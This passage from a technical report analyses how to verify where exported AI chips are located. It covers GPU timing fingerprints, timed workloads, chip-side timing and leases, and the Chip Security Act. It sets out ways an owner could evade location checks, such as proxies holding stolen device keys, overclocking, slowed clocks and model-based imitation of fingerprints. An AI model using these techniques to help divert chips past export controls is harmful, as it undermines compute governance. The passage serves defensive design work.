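The proxy has chip X's key but is a different machine. A small server cannot do an AI chip's work at an AI chip's speed. Even another GPU of the same model would differ from chip X in small manufacturing variations, which is why Alpay and Alpay, like Tee and Happel, propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint. The key alone is therefore not enough to answer a challenge that depends on those variations or on a large amount of computing.

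The proxy also cannot replace chip X when someone needs the physical chip. If an inspector visits the registered address, or the manufacturer asks for the chip back, the owner has to bring the real chip 3,000 km, produce a convincing substitute or explain why it is missing.

A nearby proxy can answer only for chips whose keys it holds. Suppose an owner diverts 1,000 chips and extracts the keys of 900. The proxy can keep those 900 passing the location check indefinitely, but the other 100 will fail whether they respond from 3,000 km away or don't respond at all.

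## Identifying the chip by timed hardware fingerprints

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead of a signature. The fingerprint is the pattern of small differences in how quickly each part of the chip works. The chip does not store this pattern as a number, and nobody can calculate it from a public key, so an attacker who has the device key still does not have the fingerprint.

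### Enrolment, seeds and replies

Before chip X goes on sale, the manufacturer runs a fingerprinting program on it and records the results. After the sale, a landmark sends the chip a request to run the program again and times the reply. Chip X passes if the new results are close enough to the recorded ones and arrive within the time limit.

A single fixed fingerprint would be as easy to copy as a key. The owner could run the program once, save the result on a server in the permitted city and send the chip abroad. The server would return the saved result at every check. Tee and Happel therefore give the program a seed, a number that changes what the program does and so changes the fingerprint. The manufacturer enrols chip X with many seeds, and the verifier uses each one only once.

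The owner must not be able to guess the seeds, or chip X could compute every response before it leaves. In Tee and Happel's simplified code, the seed is an ordinary integer, which normally has about 4.3 billion possible values. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, so chip X would need nearly 400 years to run them all. Other chips could not share the work, because their fingerprints would differ.

The verifier can use only the seeds that the manufacturer enrolled, so enrolment limits how many checks chip X can ever take. Tee and Happel's main test used eight enrolment runs per seed. At that rate, five years of checks would occupy each chip for this long before sale:

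| Frequency of checks | Seeds for five years | Enrolment time per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 260 | 1.7 hours |
| Daily | 1,825 | 12 hours |
| Hourly | 43,800 | 12 days |

Weekly checks look practical. Hourly checks would probably need a shorter program or fewer enrolment runs.

### A race between the parts of a GPU

Earlier work on GPU fingerprints came from research on web privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page could recognise a visitor's GPU by timing small drawing tasks on its different processing units. The method picked the right computer 93% of the time among ten desktops of the same model with the same Intel graphics, and 95.8% of the time among ten computers with an Nvidia GTX 1650. Among 23 computers with another Intel design, however, the best result was 63.7%.

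To check that the pattern came from the chip, Laor and colleagues swapped the hard drives of two computers and then their processors, which contained the graphics units. Swapping the drives made no difference, and the fingerprints moved with the processors.

They also tried a faster method in which the processing units race to get a lock that only one can hold at a time, and the order in which they get it is the fingerprint. On one group of ten computers, this gave 98% accuracy in 150 ms, compared with a median of 8 seconds for their drawing method. *LockedApart*, by Laor and Oren, turned the race into a tool for newer browsers. On six machines with the GTX 1650, it was 16 times faster than the drawing method and, in Chrome, 1.5 times as accurate.

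Tee and Happel built their program on a similar race, which Hohentanner and colleagues described in 2025. They tested it on Nvidia's H200, an AI chip with 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do its computing. After a warm-up, the program repeats these steps over many rounds:

1. The seed selects one thread (a single stream of instructions) on each SM and gives it a delay.
2. When its delay ends, each selected thread adds 1 to a counter that all the SMs share.
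3. The thread records the value it found in the counter, which shows its place in the race.

The program synchronises the SMs at intervals and joins the recorded values into one long list, the fingerprint. Tee and Happel refined the program by trial and error, since Nvidia does not publish enough about the chip's internals to predict the outcome of each race.

They rented 24 H200s on the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as enrolment and two as later checks, and combined the results across the possible splits. They compared fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding values, and identified the GPU by the enrolled fingerprint with the smallest total.

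| Runs used for the check | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time. In a separate test on eight GPUs and 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds differed clearly, so a saved reply to one seed would not pass as a reply to another.

The accuracy figures measure how often the right chip is the closest match among 24. Closest matching would be hard to use in a real check because every chip would need the same seeds, and an owner with several chips could see a seed when one chip is checked and have the others answer it before their turn. If each chip has its own seeds, the verifier can compare a reply only with chip X's record and must decide how large a difference to accept.

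Tee and Happel do not report how often an honest chip would exceed such a limit, or how often another H200 would fall within it. They found good separation between GPUs overall, but repeated runs on the same GPU occasionally differed widely. A strict limit would therefore reject some honest runs, and loosening it would make imitation easier.

### A map of memory delays

Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a GPU by measuring how long each SM takes to read from different regions of memory. Their program runs one SM at a time through a chain of reads, each of which has to finish before the next can start. This produces a table of delays with a row for each SM and a column for each region. They designed the method for customers who rent GPUs and want to know whether the provider has switched the machine.

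The tests covered five rented GPUs (a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000). The RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours while the program measured its SM delays about once a minute. A typical SM's delay varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and every delay map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. This is good evidence that a chip's delay pattern can survive hours of heavy use, though it comes from one chip.

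The evidence that the map can distinguish chips is weaker. Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000, and a classifier assigned the measurements from all 358 SMs to the right chip. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 SMs, so a verifier could distinguish them by counting SMs. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model would also differ.

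Their measurements did reveal which model a GPU was. The H200's SMs fall into two groups of 66, and reaching memory on the other side takes 31 extra cycles. The B200 has two groups of 74, and the V100 has no such division. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the model from small rounding differences in arithmetic, and states that these do not distinguish individual GPUs. If chip X were an H200, its owner could leave another H200 at the registered address and pass a test that identifies only the model.

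The location test placed the V100 within 270 km of its claimed data centre using 167 probes, a less precise result than for the B200. For both GPUs, the timings ruled out all 11 decoy locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. For the B200, they first had to discard one of 169 probes because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered position. An earlier test of the machine in Sofia had ruled out only nine decoys. Those nine included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, so ruling them out took much less precision than determining which side of a border the machine was on.

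Alpay and Alpay use cryptographic hashes to bind the fingerprint and the network timings into one certificate. They argue that the fingerprint then stops a relay, because another GPU could not reproduce the enrolled map. This argument fails for chip X, because the probes located the host computer, not the GPU. The hashes would show that nobody had changed either measurement afterwards, but not that both came from the same place.

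The map also has no seed, so the owner could save it and submit it again with a little added noise. A customer who runs the measuring program on a rented machine is partly protected against this because the customer controls the program. In an export check, however, the owner of the diverted chip controls both the machine and the program. To use the map there, the verifier would need a version that takes an unpredictable seed, and a landmark would itself have to time the reply.

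### What a 2.9-second run can hide

Tee and Happel's program causes the same problem as a slow signature, but on a larger scale. One run takes 2.9 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the signal's trip. A signal in a vacuum could travel 435,000 km and back in that time, so the verifier has to subtract the run time from the measured delay.

If the run time varies by 1%, or 29 ms, the verifier has to allow an extra 29 ms so that slow honest runs pass. Each extra millisecond lets a relay hide 100 km of fibre, so 29 ms could hide 2,900 km. To limit the hidden distance to 200 km, as in the running example, the verifier can allow a margin of only 2 ms for the network and the program together, which is 0.07% of the run.

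| Total margin as a share of the run | Relay hidden by a 2.9 s run | Relay hidden by a 150 ms run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 200 km | 10 km |
| 0.1% | 290 km | 15 km |
| 1% | 2,900 km | 150 km |
| 5% | 14,500 km | 750 km |

The percentages are illustrative, because Tee and Happel do not report how much the run time varied. Alpay and Alpay's 0.025% cannot be used instead, because it describes individual memory delays counted in clock cycles, and a program's run time changes with clock speed even when the number of cycles stays the same.

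A verifier could start by measuring the variation on its own H200, as it would for signatures. It could also keep the fastest of several runs, each with a new seed. Twenty runs per check would take about a minute, but weekly checks for five years would then use 5,200 seeds. Enrolling those seeds at eight runs each would take 34 hours per chip.

A shorter program would help more. The 150 ms in the table is the time Laor and colleagues needed for their race on ordinary desktop graphics hardware, and nobody has shown that a race this short can identify an H200. The verifier might instead divide the 2.9 seconds into 290 pieces of 10 ms, sending a new seed for each piece and timing each reply separately. A 1% variation in one piece is 0.1 ms, enough to hide 10 km of distance. The verifier could combine the evidence from all 290 pieces, so no single piece would have to identify the chip. Tee and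 Happel did not test such a design, and the host computer would add a delay in starting each piece, which might vary by more than 0.1 ms.

### When the owner runs the program faster

If the owner can speed up a program, they can cheat even when its run time is perfectly steady. Tee and Happel mention optimising the code and overclocking, which means running a chip above its normal clock speed, as ways to do this.

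Suppose the program always takes exactly 2.9 seconds on an honest chip, and the network adds 3 to 5 ms. The verifier sets the limit at 2.905 seconds. A relay to chip X, 3,000 km away, adds 30 ms, so chip X should fail. But if the owner makes the program run 1% faster, chip X saves 29 ms and can reply in as little as 2.904 seconds, which is within the limit. If the owner cuts the running time by about 7%, or 200 ms, chip X could in principle pass from the far side of the Earth.

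Lowering the limit would not solve this, because chips that honest owners run at normal speed would also fail. The manufacturer could reduce what the owner gains from overclocking by enrolling every chip at its highest reliable speed and requiring that speed during checks. Overclocking might also spoil the fingerprint by changing the order in which the SMs win their races, but Tee and Happel did not test this.

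In the simplified code, the warm-up runs before the program uses the seed, so an owner could warm up the GPU before the challenge arrives and skip that part of the run. To prevent this, the landmark should let the chip finish warming up before sending the seed and starting the clock.

Time estimates that depend on computing speed have a poor record. In *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles*, Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a puzzle that the cryptographer Ron Rivest published in 1999. He expected its long chain of calculations to take 35 years, allowing for progress in hardware. Two groups solved it in 2019, one in three years and three months on an ordinary desktop processor and the other in two months on custom hardware.

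Sayadi and colleagues propose setting the delay by how long signals take to pass through a special fingerprint circuit, a time that a faster computer elsewhere cannot shorten. They built a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange. In location checks, such a circuit would remove the gain from better code, but the owner would still control the chip's voltage and cooling. It would also require new hardware, whereas Tee and Happel's program runs on existing chips.

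### Imitating the chip with a model

A proxy can answer in place of chip X if it can predict chip X's replies. Engineers have faced this problem for years with physically unclonable functions (PUFs), circuits whose reply to each challenge depends on manufacturing differences. An attacker collects many challenges and replies from one circuit, trains a machine-learning model on them and uses the model to answer new challenges.

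*Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) finds that machine-learning attacks on PUFs have consistently outpaced piecemeal design improvements, and that security analyses usually assume resistance instead of proving it. Sayadi and colleagues call designing a PUF that resists machine learning an open problem. These judgements concern circuits designed to be unpredictable, but the race inside a GPU was not designed for that.

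*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), a survey of hardware security, recommends reporting how many examples a model needs as well as how accurate it becomes. If Acc(n) is a model's accuracy after training on n challenges and their replies, and τ is the accuracy an attacker needs, the number required is:

n_break = min{n : Acc(n) ≥ τ}

The owner of chip X can collect far more examples than a typical laboratory test uses. At 2.9 seconds each, one chip produces about 30,000 a day, or nearly 11 million a year. The owner can keep collecting after the diversion because they still have the chip. If a fingerprint resisted a model trained on only a few thousand examples, that would therefore be weak evidence that the owner can't forge it.

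The survey measures accuracy for replies that are single bits, but Tee and Happel's fingerprints are long lists of numbers. The model only has to come as close to chip X's record as an honest repeat run does, and honest runs vary, so it can get some numbers wrong.

The imitator's model may also not have to predict the whole fingerprint. Tee and Happel subtracted each value's average over the runs shown before plotting their fingerprints, which suggests that much of a fingerprint may be common to all H200s. A second H200 at the registered address could supply the common part for each new seed, so the model would have to predict only how chip X differs. Tee and Happel require their method to withstand an attacker who has other GPUs' replies to the same seed. They did not try to build a model themselves, and say that testing this would probably take several rounds of deliberate attack and redesign.

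A slow program makes both imitation and relaying easier. The proxy is close to the landmark, so it can spend almost all of the 2.9 seconds on its prediction. A trained model may need only a small part of that time.

Some designs use the time limit to defeat imitation. Rührmair (2009), in *SIMPL Systems*, described a device that anyone can simulate from a published description, but only detectably more slowly than the device runs. Majzoobi and Koushanfar, in *Time-bounded Authentication of FPGAs*, built a version of this idea. They measured the delays of each FPGA's components and put them in a public database. At each check, the verifier sends a new arrangement of the circuits along with the challenges. The genuine chip answers at once, and the verifier, which has no deadline, checks the answer by simulating the same arrangement. An impostor would have to work out the arrangement and simulate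 it before the deadline.

A GPU with this property would also solve the enrolment problem, because the verifier could calculate the reply to any seed instead of storing replies in advance. But nobody has an accurate public model of an H200's races that is known to be slower than the chip, and users cannot rearrange a GPU's circuits as they can an FPGA's.

### Restarts, temperature and software updates

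An honest chip must give recognisable replies for years. Tee and Happel leave open whether their fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing and changes in temperature, and the earlier browser research gives reason for concern. Laor and colleagues trained their classifier on one group of computers and found that its accuracy after a restart was 50.3%, compared with up to 93% in their main test of that group. Some machines kept the same fingerprint, but others had a different one after every restart.

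Software also affected the results. A classifier trained on version 80 of the Chrome browser identified about 90% of fingerprints from that version, but only about 60% from version 81. Training it on both versions brought accuracy back to about 90%. A new GPU driver might have a similar effect, and the manufacturer cannot enrol a chip with a driver that does not exist yet. The verifier could require the chip to load the software used at enrolment for each check, but this would interrupt the owner's work.

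The browser fingerprints remained more accurate than guessing throughout a 24-day test, though accuracy in Chrome declined slightly. Laor and colleagues found that temperature had no effect between 26.4 and 37 °C, but they did not test outside those limits. The RTX 5090 in Alpay and Alpay's six-hour run had a median temperature of 62 °C, so a busy AI chip may run well above the range Laor and colleagues tested.

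Majzoobi and Koushanfar corrected for such changes by adjusting the FPGA's clock using its temperature and voltage sensors, and by comparing pairs of similar circuits so that a change affecting both would cancel out. A race may be partly protected in the same way, because slowing all the SMs equally should leave much of their order unchanged. Tee and Happel suggest either modelling the remaining drift or enrolling each chip under a range of conditions, which would multiply the enrolment time.

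### From 24 chips to thousands

Tee and Happel's result for two runs is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%. If honest chips failed at that rate, a weekly check of a 10,000-chip registry would produce 150 false alarms each time. Tee and Happel expect a larger registry to need more runs at both enrolment and checking.

Laor and colleagues' fingerprinting was much less accurate outside the laboratory. They collected about 370,000 fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In a test on roughly 2,000 of these devices, with ten enrolment sessions for each, the closest match was correct 9.2% of the time. This is far better than the 0.05% expected from guessing, but useless as proof of identity. The comparison is unfair to Tee and Happel's method, because browsers restrict access to the GPU and the volunteers' computers were busy with other work. A location check is also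 easier in one respect, because the owner has already claimed to have a particular chip and the verifier only needs to test that claim.

In a later version of the browser research, a strict limit rejected most genuine visits. *DrawnApart* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fingerprint matched the graphics hardware that a computer reported. When the limit was set to catch 99% of false reports, only 19.4% of genuine visits passed. At 99.9%, only 9% did. A website can ask users who fail for a second proof of identity, but a verifier who failed four out of five genuine chips would learn almost nothing from a failure.

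### Keeping the enrolment records secret

Anyone who obtains chip X's enrolled fingerprints can load them onto a proxy, which will then answer every check correctly and on time. The list of seeds needs the same protection. Even without the fingerprints, an owner who learned the 260 seeds for five years of weekly checks could run them all on chip X in 13 minutes, save the replies and ship the chip.

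The registry would therefore be as valuable to smugglers as the manufacturer's issuing key, and a theft from it could affect every enrolled chip. The verifier can limit the damage by not storing the records on the landmarks. A landmark needs only one seed at a time and can send the timed reply to a central server for comparison. Someone who broke into a landmark would then learn few unused seeds and no fingerprints.

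Replacing the records after a leak would be difficult. Laor and colleagues describe a login method in which a device answers an old challenge at each visit and enrols a new one for the next. This suits a user who wants the website to recognise only their own device. But the owner of chip X would see each new seed and its reply during enrolment and could save both for a proxy. To enrol new seeds safely, the verifier would need to hold the chip itself, or at least supervise the machine that runs it.

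The same difficulty limits Tee and Happel's suggestion of using many different fingerprinting programs. They argue that an attacker who had defeated every known program would still fear a new one at the next check. But if the manufacturer never ran the new program on chip X, the verifier has no earlier result to compare against. Any reserve programs would have to be run on the chip before its sale and kept secret along with their results.

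Chips already in use, including exported H100s and H200s, have no such records unless the manufacturer made them. An inspector could enrol these chips on site, but would first have to confirm by other means that each chip was the one listed in the registry.

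## Timed workloads and timing done by the chip itself

A small server acting as a proxy cannot do an AI accelerator's work, so a verifier can time a heavy computation instead of a signature. The chip can also do the timing itself, by sending the challenge and limiting itself if the landmark's reply is late. Neither check relies on the device key. Nobody appears to have tested either one as a location check on AI chips, so their conditions and worked examples are calculations rather than test results.

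### Testing a whole site at once

Suppose an owner registers 1,000 chips at a site near the landmark, keeps 10 there and ships 990 abroad. The owner has all 1,000 device keys, so a proxy passes every signature check. The landmark sends 1,000 tasks at the same moment, one for each registered chip. Each task starts from a fresh random seed and keeps an honest chip fully busy for a time W. The 10 remaining chips would each have to do 100 tasks, which takes 100W. If the time limit for replies is slightly above W, only 10 of the 1,000 replies arrive on time.

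The landmark has to send all the tasks at the same time. If it tested 1,000 claimed chips in batches of 10, the same 10 real chips could pass all 100 batches. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where one computer can pose as many. According to Nethermind's summary of the same name, a cheat with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pose as at most ⌊ρ⌋ members if the tests are simultaneous, and as any number if they are not.

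For the same reason, the verifier has to test neighbouring sites at the same time. Otherwise, the owner could rent chips from a cloud provider across town for the few seconds the test lasts. Even with simultaneous tests, the owner could still use accelerators outside the registry.

A pass shows how much computing capacity is near the landmark, but not which chips provide it. Another 990 accelerators of the same speed would also pass, although buying or renting them would use up much of the profit from the diversion. A newer chip that finishes the task three times as fast could replace three of the older ones. If chip X were the only one missing out of 1,000, the test would probably not detect its absence.

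### What SAGE measured on a GPU

Timed computation is the basis of software-based attestation, which checks what code a device is running without relying on a secret inside the device. The verifier sends a random number, and the device uses it to compute a checksum over its own code. The program is designed so that tampering with it makes the result wrong or late. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, lists the assumptions behind such schemes: the device gets no help from other machines, nobody can speed the code up or split it between machines, and the verifier is at most one network hop away. A location check over the internet cannot rely on any of these assumptions.

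*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) implements such a scheme for Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. It avoids stored secrets partly because attackers have extracted them from hardware before. Its verifier runs in a protected area of the host's processor, so the timing doesn't involve a network.

The checksum kept all 108 of the GPU's computing units busy. Over 100 runs it took 494.1 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 ms, and the alarm was set to go off above 496.4 ms. The main loop had 428 instructions, and adding one more that did nothing raised the average to 497.7 ms. The lowest reported time was then 496.6 ms, so the alarm would have caught the change.

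That is a margin of only 0.2 ms, much less than the 2 ms of network slack in the running example, so a distant landmark could not use SAGE to check a chip's software. It could still use a similar task to measure capacity, because 10 chips doing the work of 1,000 would take 49 seconds instead of half a second.

Ivanov and colleagues also tried versions that rewrite some of their own instructions while they run, which blocks certain kinds of tampering:

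| Version of the checksum | Time on the GPU | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time to check the answer on a server's CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 0.49 s | 99% | 22–102 s |
| Self-modifying | 0.13 s | 75% | 10–47 s |
| Self-modifying, with an extra inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 8–39 minutes |

For a timed workload, the share of peak speed matters most, because an attacker can use any capacity the program leaves idle. The version with fixed instructions ran about 230% faster than the same function compiled with Nvidia's standard tools. If a verifier sent out the compiled version, an attacker could save a lot of time by rewriting it. Even running at 99% of peak doesn't rule out a shortcut that needs fewer instructions. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the GPU's clock speed, so their results do not cover overclocking.

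The verifier has to check the answers, because otherwise a cheap server could return random numbers on time. Checking 1,000 replies at 22 seconds each would take one server about six hours, but the verifier can check a random sample instead. If 5% of the replies are false, checking 90 of them will catch at least one false reply 99% of the time. A verifier with its own A100 could also compute the right answers beforehand, at half a second each.

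### Forwarding the work to the diverted chips

An owner facing this test would probably forward the tasks to the 990 chips abroad. Those are real accelerators, so they finish in time W, and only the extra trip can reveal them. Let R be the delay that the relay adds, which is 10 ms for 1,000 km of fibre. As in a fingerprint check, the owner can win back part of it by overclocking the chips or improving the code. If this saves a fraction f of the computing time, the fastest forwarded reply arrives R − fW later than the fastest honest one. The verifier always catches forwarding if that difference is greater than the slack, S:

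R − fW > S, or W < (R − S)/f

Here the slack S covers variation in computing time as well as in the network. With a 5% saving, a 1,000 km relay and no slack, each task must take less than 200 ms.

| Computing time the owner can save | Longest task, 1,000 km relay, no slack | Longest task, 1,000 km relay, 2 ms slack | Longest task, 3,000 km relay, 2 ms slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 ms | 800 ms | 2,800 ms |
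| 5% | 200 ms | 160 ms | 560 ms |
| 50% | 20 ms | 16 ms | 56 ms |
| 100% | 10 ms | 8 ms | 28 ms |

SAGE's 494 ms run would be too long for this purpose, since a saving of 2% would make up for the whole 1,000 km.

The last row assumes an infinitely fast helper, as does *VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011), which presents timed checks for network cards and other computer peripherals. *VIPER* requires that the time needed to forward the challenge and return the answer exceed the honest computing time by a detectable margin. It excludes overclocking and other physical changes to the device, but assuming that the helper computes instantly already covers any overclocking of the distant machine.

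An AI chip's owner could realistically save a lot of time by dividing one task between several machines. SAGE gives each computing unit its own challenge and adds the results, so a second GPU could apparently take half the units' work and nearly halve the time. Ivanov and colleagues deal with other GPUs in the same computer by securing the most powerful one first. They suggest countering a GPU elsewhere by shortening the checksum until its time limit is below the network delay. At SAGE's speed, an 8 ms task would have about 1,600 iterations instead of 100,000.

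### What repeated rounds improve

Short tasks are good at exposing a relay but poor at exposing a small shortage of chips. If n chips on site share N tasks evenly and each saves a fraction f of the time, they finish after (N/n)(1 − f)W. They pass if this is no more than W + S, so the smallest share of the chips that the owner has to keep on site is:

n/N = (1 − f)W / (W + S)

With a 5% saving and 2 ms of slack, the owner of 1,000 registered chips could remove 61 of them and still pass a test made of 160 ms tasks. With 8 ms tasks, the owner could remove 240.

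Repeating the test can reduce that number. After each answer, the landmark sends a new random number, and the next task depends on both. The verifier judges the average time over all rounds. If honest network delays vary between 3 and 5 ms and are independent from round to round, averaging 100 rounds cuts the slack from 2 ms to about 0.3 ms. The owner could then remove only 84 chips from a test with 8 ms tasks. Congestion that lasts for the whole test would not average out.

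A hundred such rounds, each with about 4 ms of network delay, would take a chip 1.2 seconds, plus the time to pause its normal work.

Repetition does not help against an owner who saves more time in each round than the relay adds. With 300 ms tasks, a 5% saving is 15 ms per round and a 1,000 km relay adds 10 ms, so forwarded replies arrive early in every round. The tasks have to be short enough that the saving is smaller than the relay's delay.

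Each round also has to wait for a new number from the landmark. A 1,000 km relay adds 10 ms to each round, which comes to one second over 100 rounds of 100 ms. A 5% saving in computing time recovers half of that, so the chips finish half a second late. If the chips could compute all 10 seconds of work from a single seed, the relay would add its 10 ms only once, and the 5% saving would easily hide it.

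### Asking for part of the result at the last moment

Li and colleagues describe another way to expose a helper. The device keeps many running results but returns only one. The next challenge arrives just before the reply is due and determines which result to return. A distant helper does not know which result will be needed, so it has to send all of them.

A verifier could use the same idea on a larger scale. Each chip would fill 10 GB of its memory with numbers calculated from its seed. The landmark would then request a randomly chosen entry and time only that reply. Looking up an entry takes very little time, so the usual 5 ms limit could apply. Overclocking would no longer help a relay, because the heavy computation would happen before the timing starts.

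To answer for 990 distant chips, the site would need a copy of all their results, or 9.9 TB, before the question arrived. Transferring that much data over a 100 Gbit/s line takes about 13 minutes. The landmark would have to send its question soon after an honest chip could have finished, so that the 10 chips on site had no time to produce the other results themselves. The calculation would also have to be designed so that nobody can work out one entry quickly without computing most of the rest. A GPU version would need testing, particularly to measure how much delay the host adds to each lookup.

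### When the chip times the landmark

A workload test measures a whole site. To act on chip X alone without trusting its key, a designer can have the chip measure its own distance from the landmark. IAPS notes that either side could start the timed exchange and that the choice could affect security, but leaves the matter there. O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip could determine its own location and restrict itself in an export-controlled area. A simple version would work as follows:

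1. Chip X generates a 128-bit random challenge, starts a counter and sends the challenge to the landmark.
2. The landmark signs the challenge with its own private key and returns the signature.
3. The chip stops the counter and checks the signature against the landmark's public key, which the manufacturer stored in the chip.
4. If the signature is valid and took no more than 5 ms to arrive, the chip runs normally until the next check. Otherwise it slows down or stops.

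Suppose chip X is 3,000 km from the landmark and the owner has the chip's device key. The real landmark's signature arrives at least 20 ms after the chip sends its challenge, so the chip limits itself. A false landmark beside the chip could reply on time, but it would need the real landmark's private key, which was never inside chip X. A proxy at the registered address can't help either. It can ask the landmark to sign challenges, but it doesn't know the chip's next challenge until the chip has sent it.

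This depends on the owner being unable to predict or repeat the challenges. If restarting the chip made it produce the same numbers, the owner could collect the landmark's signatures in advance. SAGE includes a random number generator that uses races between a GPU's cores, much like those behind some hardware fingerprints. The generator takes about 8 ms to produce 256 bits, so a chip using that method would have to generate the challenge before starting its counter.

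The verifier learns very little from the exchange. A proxy can send requests in chip X's name, so the landmark's records do not prove that the real chip made them. If the chip signed reports of its measurements with its device key, the owner could forge them. The benefit is that the diverted chip stops being useful, whatever the records contain.

### Which keys and signatures it still needs

Chip-side timing moves the trust from the chip's key to the landmark's key and the chip's firmware:

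| What the attacker has | Effect on chip-side timing |
|---|---|
| Chip X's device key | None, because the exchange does not use it |
| The landmark's private key, by theft | A false landmark works for every chip that accepts this key |
| A public-key break, with an elliptic-curve landmark signature | The same, after computing the landmark's key |
| A public-key break, with only the landmark's signature quantum-resistant | Forged firmware can leave out the check |
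| A public-key break, with both signatures quantum-resistant | None |

An attacker with a quantum computer would gain far more from breaking a landmark's key than from breaking one chip's. The two computations take about the same time, but the landmark's key can be used against every chip that relies on that landmark. The chips therefore need a way to reject a compromised landmark key.

The firmware signature matters just as much, because firmware enforces the limit. If the code that checks firmware is permanently built into the chip and accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, no update can fix this.

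A laboratory that can extract a key might also be able to disable the limit. O'Gara and colleagues say that designers need to better understand how attackers could get around restrictions on a chip's performance. Disabling the limit differs from reading a key because the altered chip has to keep running reliably afterwards. No published work compares the two tasks for AI chips.

### Why the chip's clock matters

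When the chip times the round trip itself, the owner can cheat by slowing the chip's clock. From 3,000 km away, a clock running at quarter speed would record the 20 ms round trip as 5 ms, so the chip would pass. At 1,000 km, where the minimum round trip is 6.7 ms, three-quarters speed would be enough.

O'Gara and colleagues raise the need for a secure clock near the chip in connection with satellite positioning. When the chip itself does the timing, the clock should be inside the chip's package, because the owner can replace a clock on the circuit board. *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* reports the first implementation of a timing-based attestation protocol that uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. If an AI chip relied on a separate security chip like this for timing, the owner could interfere with the wiring between them.

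In the running example, the clock only has to be accurate enough to reveal a slowdown of a quarter or more. The chip could compare its main clock with a simple oscillator built into the same silicon and fail the check if the two differed by, say, 10%. The designer would have to confirm that the owner could not slow both together by changing the voltage or temperature.

### Why a proxy can pass on an ordinary lease

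A lease also makes a chip stop working when it fails a location check, but the landmark does the timing. In the 5G design by Rajaraman and colleagues, the verifier returns a signed lease after every passed round, naming the chip, the round and an expiry time. The chip can compute only while it has a valid lease. If challenges stop arriving, a watchdog circuit lets the lease run out, and the chip resumes work after its next pass. PowerCATS, the power-line design, instead permanently erased a key after a failure, which would eventually disable honest chips too.

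Rajaraman and colleagues assume that the chip's package resists tampering. If the device key leaks anyway, a proxy can start a session as chip X, pass the timed round, receive the lease and forward it to chip X, 3,000 km away. Nobody times the forwarding, so the lease only has to arrive before it expires. If the chip checks only the signature, its own identity, the round number and the expiry time, it will accept the lease and keep running.

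The offline licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe have the same weakness when a chip must pass a location check to get one. Each licence contains a device number and a counter, so an owner cannot use it on another chip or use it twice. But a proxy can still pass the licence on to the chip with that device number.

A lease can resist a stolen device key if the designer ties the lease to a secret that the chip creates for each session. Chip X would accept only a lease for a session it had opened itself. If the proxy opens its own session, chip X rejects the resulting lease. If the proxy forwards chip X's half of the key exchange, only chip X and the landmark have the session key, so the timed replies have to come from chip X, 3,000 km away, and arrive late.

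In this version, the landmark keeps the precise clock, and the chip needs a clock only to tell when a lease has expired. The scheme fails if the owner can read session keys out of the running chip. After a public-key break, it needs a quantum-resistant key exchange as well as the two quantum-resistant signatures. Rajaraman and colleagues already specify one, ML-KEM. The landmark would still record a pass for the proxy's session, so the verifier would not know that chip X had moved.

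### What the Chip Security Act says about limiting a chip

Chip-side timing and location-based leases are both forms of geofencing, which means restricting a device by location. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill of the same name, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

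The Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause it quotes only prevents the Commerce Department from using the Act to require them. It does not prohibit manufacturers from building them into their chips. The clause seems less likely to cover a timed workload, which takes up some of a chip's time but doesn't restrict the chip afterwards.

Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier version of the Chip Security Act that went further by requiring Commerce to assess whether chips needed additional mechanisms, including ones that reduce performance or act as a kill switch. It would not have required Commerce to impose them.

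In early December 2026, the last senator whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her unnamed sources said the text had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and negotiators had not yet published its final wording. If the geofencing clause survives, the Act can require manufacturers to report where their chips are, but it will not require them to build chips that stop working in the wrong place.

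## Checking for proxies and acting on a suspected key

If an owner may have copied device keys, passing a timing check is only weak evidence of where a chip is. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining continuous timing checks with periodic video inspections, and visits for high-risk exports or when anomalies arise. A careful proxy produces no anomalies, so visits triggered by anomalies would never reach its owner. The verifier therefore has to search the records for owners' mistakes and also examine some chips in person, however normal their records look.

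### What the registry should record

IAPS suggests that a chip registry might list each chip's serial number, buyer and deployment site. To look for proxies, the verifier should also store the chip's public key and the delay and source network address of every signed reply.

Export paperwork cannot replace such a registry. According to Avellar and Grunewald, licence applications and export filings give BIS the quantities and end users, but they count shipments over time rather than what is at a site today. The general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Only Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres with a special authorisation, have to keep such logs and report twice a year.

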